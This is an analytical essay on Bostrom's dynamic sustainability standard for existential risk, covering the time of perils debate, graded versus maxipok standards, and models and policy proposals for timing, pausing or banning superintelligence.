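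A second reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely to be true. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The figures in the table partly support this. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If the later risk were one in a million per century, it would be worth about 160*v*. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly objects that Thorstad must think humanity has essentially no chance of ever bringing the risk close to zero.

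Thorstad answers that nobody has justified giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. The hypothesis says that risk is startlingly high now, will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He compares it with a "time of carols" in which everybody is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. That would matter enormously if it were true, but he argues that nobody should give it a probability of 1 per cent. Yetter-Chappell replies in the comments that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, and that the point had been about how expected value works, not about any particular probability.

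The comparison seems unfair, because people in every generation want to survive and will put some effort into it, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* added that risk must have been low for most of history, or humanity would not be here. If it is high today, something has already changed, and a later fall is not obviously more surprising than a permanent rise. Another commenter pointed out that risk might oscillate or drift, and that many such patterns would keep it high for a long time. On this evidence, it is hard to defend either a near-zero probability that risk will fall or confidence that it will.

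That is a particular problem for dynamic sustainability. A small chance of lasting safety can justify a great effort to reach it, but it does not mean humanity has a trajectory with a *high probability* of avoiding catastrophe. If the time of perils hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true and risk otherwise stays high, even the trajectory that minimises the risk will probably end in catastrophe.

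### Technological maturity is the right goal

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk in *Democratising Risk*. They describe it as combining transhumanism (which favours using technology to surpass human limits), total utilitarianism (which seeks the greatest total welfare) and strong longtermism (which gives priority to effects on the far future). Most people hold none of these views. Cremer and Kemp ask how the field can include diverse human preferences and visions of the future.

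Their criticism applies to Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation, which covers even a peaceful civilisation that never reaches technological maturity. People content with such a civilisation might be surprised that Bostrom calls it an existential catastrophe. The word "catastrophe" makes a contested ideal look like a safety standard that everybody accepts.

Bostrom replies with his argument from option value, since a mature civilisation could still decide to live simply. He also argues that one need not be a utilitarian to care about existential risk. He suggests that people may have a duty as custodians to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors, and that many religious outlooks would deplore a catastrophe. He also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought of humanity's future as a vast project shared across generations.

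These outlooks support humanity's survival much more clearly than they support technological maturity. A society that passes on its inheritance for a million years has fulfilled the custodian's duty even if it never builds a self-replicating probe. It would need much better technology to outlive the Earth, but perhaps nothing close to the feasible maximum.

Option value gives more support, but for the slightly different goal of keeping the *ability* to reach maturity. Humanity would lose that ability if, for instance, a surveillance state forbade research for ever. But humanity might instead remain free and well informed for 100,000 years, with every generation considering further development and declining it, until a supernova kills everybody. Bostrom would have to classify this as an existential catastrophe, even though each generation left the next one free to choose, as the argument from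 option value requires.

Capabilities can also be dangerous even if most people leave them unused. A civilisation that could quickly build anything could quickly build a weapon and destroy itself, leaving nobody with any options. So people who disagree about the good life could more easily agree to keep maturity within reach than to pursue it. Bostrom could accept that aim with little change to the rest of his argument, but he would have to give up the claim that a freely chosen modest future is comparable to extinction.

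### Avoiding catastrophe is the right measure

Even if humanity should aim for maturity, two trajectories could be equally likely to avoid catastrophe and still lead to futures of very different value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which advanced bioweapons have created a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would eliminate that risk. But the government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, humanity should accept the government, although it would be the worse choice.

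The essay splits the effect of an action on the expected value of the future into two parts:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action and 1 means with it. Suppose that K₀, the value without the government, is 100. The gain in safety then adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, but the loss of quality subtracts 5, so the government lowers the expected value of the future by 4. Bostrom's standard does not account for this 5 per cent loss, which is irremediable but not dismal.

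Bostrom has conceded that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they do, small differences among the good ones hardly matter. He has also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts that they would. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also settle different parts of space, and if only some used their share well, the future could have any value between nearly nothing and nearly the maximum.

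The essay considers two other reasons for expecting a sharp division. The first is that there may be an upper limit to how valuable a future can be, and most decent futures might come close to it. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously from one another. The second is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that only futures devoted to them would have much value. Even then, a future's value would depend on the share of resources people devoted to those uses.

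Bostrom could still reply that the effects of most changes short of catastrophe will fade over millions of years. This reply is strong when applied to many ordinary reforms. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last. Both mechanisms are speculative, but so is the permanent stagnation that Bostrom takes seriously. A regime that can prevent progress forever could presumably also preserve a moderate injustice forever.

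Ord's *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023) gives a convenient way to picture what a graded standard would measure. Ord draws a curve *v(t)* for the value humanity realises at each time, and the area under the curve until humanity ends is the value of the whole future. Preventing an early extinction lets the curve continue. An *enhancement* multiplies the curve's height by a constant factor from then on, so a 5 per cent enhancement adds 5 per cent to the whole area. An *advancement* shifts the curve to the left, making everything happen earlier. If humanity's end date is fixed, this adds a little more time at the end of the curve. If the end comes earlier by the same amount, humanity gains nothing at the end and loses a stretch at the beginning.

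On a graded standard, the best trajectory is the one with the greatest expected value. Suppose one course has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and leading to a future worth 60, while another has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it and leading to a future worth 90. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, their expected values are 54 and 72. The second course is therefore better on the graded standard, though the first is better on Bostrom's measure because it is more likely to avoid catastrophe.

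The graded measure is more accurate if the numbers are right, but nobody knows how to obtain them. Bostrom meant his genie to show that people may be badly wrong about which futures are good, and someone who accepts an extra 10 per cent risk of catastrophe for a better future is relying heavily on their own judgement of this. People with very different ideals can at least all want a high chance of survival.

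It is easier to agree that permanent choices should wait. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Such measures don't require anyone to know which future is best. But in the world government case, waiting would leave the bioweapons in terrorists' hands. A government that needed a new mandate every twenty years might remove the danger without the permanent loss, provided that it would step down if it failed to get one.

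## What it implies for AI development

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom treats AI as both a danger on the way to technological maturity and part of maturity itself. He names machine intelligence, along with advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, as a likely source of significant existential risk in the coming decades. He also expects a mature civilisation to be able to build *superintelligent* minds, which would think far better than any human. This is one reason he expects such a civilisation to be safe, since it could ask these minds to foresee dangers and plan against them.

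### Delay and renunciation

A permanent ban on advanced AI that kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity would be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. A ban would not necessarily do this, because maturity requires only the ability to build superintelligence. But a ban that also covered research would probably stop people from ever learning how to build it.

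A long delay, by contrast, might matter little. Bostrom called several million years "brief" in a passage that was not about AI, but the same reasoning applies, because a century is a negligible part of a future that could last for billions of years. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mentions his earlier finding that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best for all possible future people, if they lower existential risk.

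The 2013 standard thus allows long delays in launching superintelligence but weighs very heavily against giving it up permanently. Suppose humanity had to make a final choice between launching a superintelligence that was 99 per cent likely to kill everybody and never reaching maturity. Under maxipok, humanity should launch, because a 1 per cent chance of an acceptable outcome is better than none. Hardly anybody would agree, which is a further reason to doubt that a peaceful but permanently modest future is comparable to extinction. Humanity does not face this choice as long as it can wait and launch later at lower risk.

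Bostrom's point that the order of inventions matters leads to *differential technological development*, a policy he had already recommended in 2002, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens. They think this may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. For AI, the policy would mean speeding up research on how to understand, test and contain AI systems, and slowing the growth of their capabilities.

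Making AI safer is hard to separate from advancing it. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but also makes it more useful, so companies have more reason to build the next one. Slowing a technology is also harder than speeding one up. Bostrom warned in 2013 that giving up a dangerous line of research might require every state to take part, since a single state that continued could undo the benefit. By contrast, a country can fund safety research on its own.

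### How long to wait

The distinction between state risk and transition risk comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls transition risk "step risk". State risks, such as asteroid strikes, or nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons, grow with the time humanity is exposed to them. Speed does not reduce a transition risk in the same way, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Launching a superintelligence would be mainly a transition risk, and a successful launch might end many state risks.

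A simple model shows how the two trade off. Let *m* be the background hazard, meaning the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything except the launch. Let *P* be the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe, which falls at a proportional rate *s* as safety research advances. Assume that a successful launch removes all later risk. If humanity launches after *t* years, its chance of survival is

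e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of *s* × *P*, but it also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which would spoil a launch that would have succeeded at a rate of *m* × (1 − *P*). Survival is highest when these are equal, which happens at

P = m / (m + s)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. The launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, so launching immediately would give an 80 per cent chance of survival in every case.

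| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Survival | Survival after waiting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 99 years | 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% | 90% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% | 37% |

The lowest hazard is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. If humanity faced only those risks, it could wait a century and lose almost nothing. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, waiting more than about 19 years would be worse than launching immediately.

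These results depend heavily on how quickly waiting makes a launch safer. If *s* and the background hazard were both 1 per cent a year, humanity should accept any launch risk up to 50 per cent, so it should launch at once. With the same slow progress but a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, it should wait about 79 years. Nobody knows what *s* would be during a pause. It could be close to zero if safety researchers can learn little without more capable systems to study.

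The assumption that success removes all later risk is an extreme version of the time of perils hypothesis. If a successful launch left the background hazard unchanged, launching would only add to the total risk, and it would be safest never to launch. The model also assumes a single decision-maker who cares about humanity as a whole. By the same formula, a government that believed it faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of being destroyed by its rivals would launch once the launch risk fell to 9 per cent, even if humanity would do best to wait until it fell to 1 per cent.

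Binder's 2021 timing model has the same structure. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If "safety" means the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *P*, this gives the formula above whenever *P* falls at a constant rate. In both models, if the background hazard never falls, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because catastrophe is otherwise certain.

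### Faster growth and long-run risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether speeding up technology in general makes an existential catastrophe more likely. They begin with pure state risk, where the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster growth then means less time at each level. If humanity has to pass through a level with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the risk of catastrophe is 18 per cent if that takes 100 years and less than 10 per cent if it takes 50. Speeding up may raise this year's risk by bringing a more dangerous level closer, while lowering the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster growth still doesn't lower the chance of survival.

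This doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to buy safety:

hazard = δ × A^α × x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and δ, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, a richer society spends more on safety, so the hazard can rise and then fall. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

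In their illustration, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap forward raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the figures are not forecasts.

The result becomes ambiguous if the risk comes from the transition itself. Suppose each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. Doing the experiments sooner changes when a disaster might happen but not how likely it is. Stopping would avoid the later experiments. If running several at once makes each more dangerous, speeding up raises the total risk. A good safety policy makes it more likely that speed helps, especially when one measure covers many experiments. For instance, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects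 against accidents at every laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

Two of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumptions limit what their paper implies for AI. Their main result assumes that all technology speeds up evenly. They also describe a case in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety advances no faster than before, and humanity's chance of survival drops from positive to zero. A race to build superintelligence looks more like that case than like even growth. When they add policy to their model, they also assume that governments balance safety and consumption optimally. They say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

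### The surgery analogy

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom describes the decision about superintelligence as a choice "between different risky trajectories". Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and other technologies may make the world more dangerous. He compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient could die during surgery, but would probably die within months without it. Waiting for a better surgeon may be sensible, though not for too long.

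The patient in this analogy is everybody now alive. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of somebody who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then increases average life expectancy if the risk of killing everybody is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

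Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety improves with time. His formula is nearly the same as the one above, but *m* is now the yearly risk that a person dies of any cause, which he sets at 2.5 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about three and a half months, and humanity accepts a 19 per cent risk of extinction. When *m* was a background *existential* risk of 0.1 per cent, the best wait was 30 years and the accepted risk was 1 per cent.

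Bostrom then adds several complications to the model, including people's preference for earlier benefits and their reluctance to risk their lives. He argues that safety research would advance fastest just after developers had a system capable of superintelligence but before they deployed it widely, because they could then test the system itself. In many versions of the model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

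The 2013 standard gives some support to the late pause, since a year of waiting is more worthwhile when it adds more safety. It gives much less support to the swift approach, because the main reason to hurry is to prevent the deaths of existing people. But a late pause is risky. Bostrom notes that nearly superintelligent systems could help people make bioweapons or provoke a major war, so the background hazard may be highest just when developers should be waiting. The leading developers are also only months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone.

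In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he is leaving the interests of possible future generations, and with them the analysis of existential risk, for later work. The paper therefore does not apply the standard he proposed in 2013, and its 97 per cent figure does not measure how much risk a sustainable trajectory allows.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer is too convenient. He calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He expects readers to conclude that AI developers should hurry, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström adds that most people would be appalled by the gamble, partly because they care about future generations. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but Häggström argues that nobody should launch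 a superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population consents.

Bostrom has answered similar objections from other readers. He says the focus on existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, though he would not defend it as correct or endorse it all things considered. He also argues that governments already care far more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia. He thinks his earlier papers on existential risk were even further from how governments decide, but that it was still worth working out the papers' implications.

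This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but not of using it to set policy, because even a fairly modest concern for the future changes its advice. One reader offered a useful test, which is to suppose that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with an initial launch risk of 20 per cent, that would justify waiting about eleven years instead of three and a half months, and would cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 7 per cent.

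### Bans and pauses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. As Bostrom reads them, they want a treaty of unlimited duration but still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition.

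On that reading, their proposal is compatible with a sustainable trajectory. If the launch risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 2 per cent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about 150 years and an 82 per cent chance of survival, compared with 1 per cent for launching now. Making people more intelligent first is also one way to follow Bostrom's 2013 recommendation to gain insight before capability. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous a launch would be and how fast the danger would fall.

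A ban could still become permanent without anybody intending it. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that their successors would then have the same reason to wait. His other worries about pauses include:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.
- Development may move into secret or military programmes, or to less cooperative countries.
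- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

A developer that uses its lead over competitors to pause avoids most of these problems, because the pause ends when somebody catches up. A tightly enforced international ban is more effective but also more likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work elsewhere. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possible effects are.

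US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause less capable but still advanced AI until a new federal regulator had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

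The pause is reversible because it ends when the regulator is ready. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent, and the sponsors' summary gives no expiry date or conditions for lifting it. But a later Congress could repeal the ban like any other statute, so passing it would not in itself be an existential catastrophe. The bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence everywhere, and these could be much harder to undo.

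The ban may also be too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If so, the ban might stop people from using such systems for safety research. A version closer to Bostrom's 2013 standard would allow that research under supervision and state what evidence of safety would justify lifting the ban. Such a condition would be better than a fixed end date, since nobody knows in advance when a launch will be safe enough.

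### What the standard excludes

Dynamic sustainability rules out any attempt to permanently prevent technological maturity, including through a ban on AI that later generations could not lift. It also rules out launching a superintelligence early to get its benefits sooner, if waiting would lower the total risk. For the same reason, it rules out an open-ended pause if other dangers accumulate and nobody uses the time to make a launch safer.

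The dynamic sustainability standard does not settle whether governments should pause AI now, later or at all. Two people can accept it, agree that a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and give opposite advice. Someone who thinks that safety improves by 10 per cent a year and that the background hazard is 0.1 per cent should favour waiting 30 years, while someone who thinks that both figures are 1 per cent should favour launching today.
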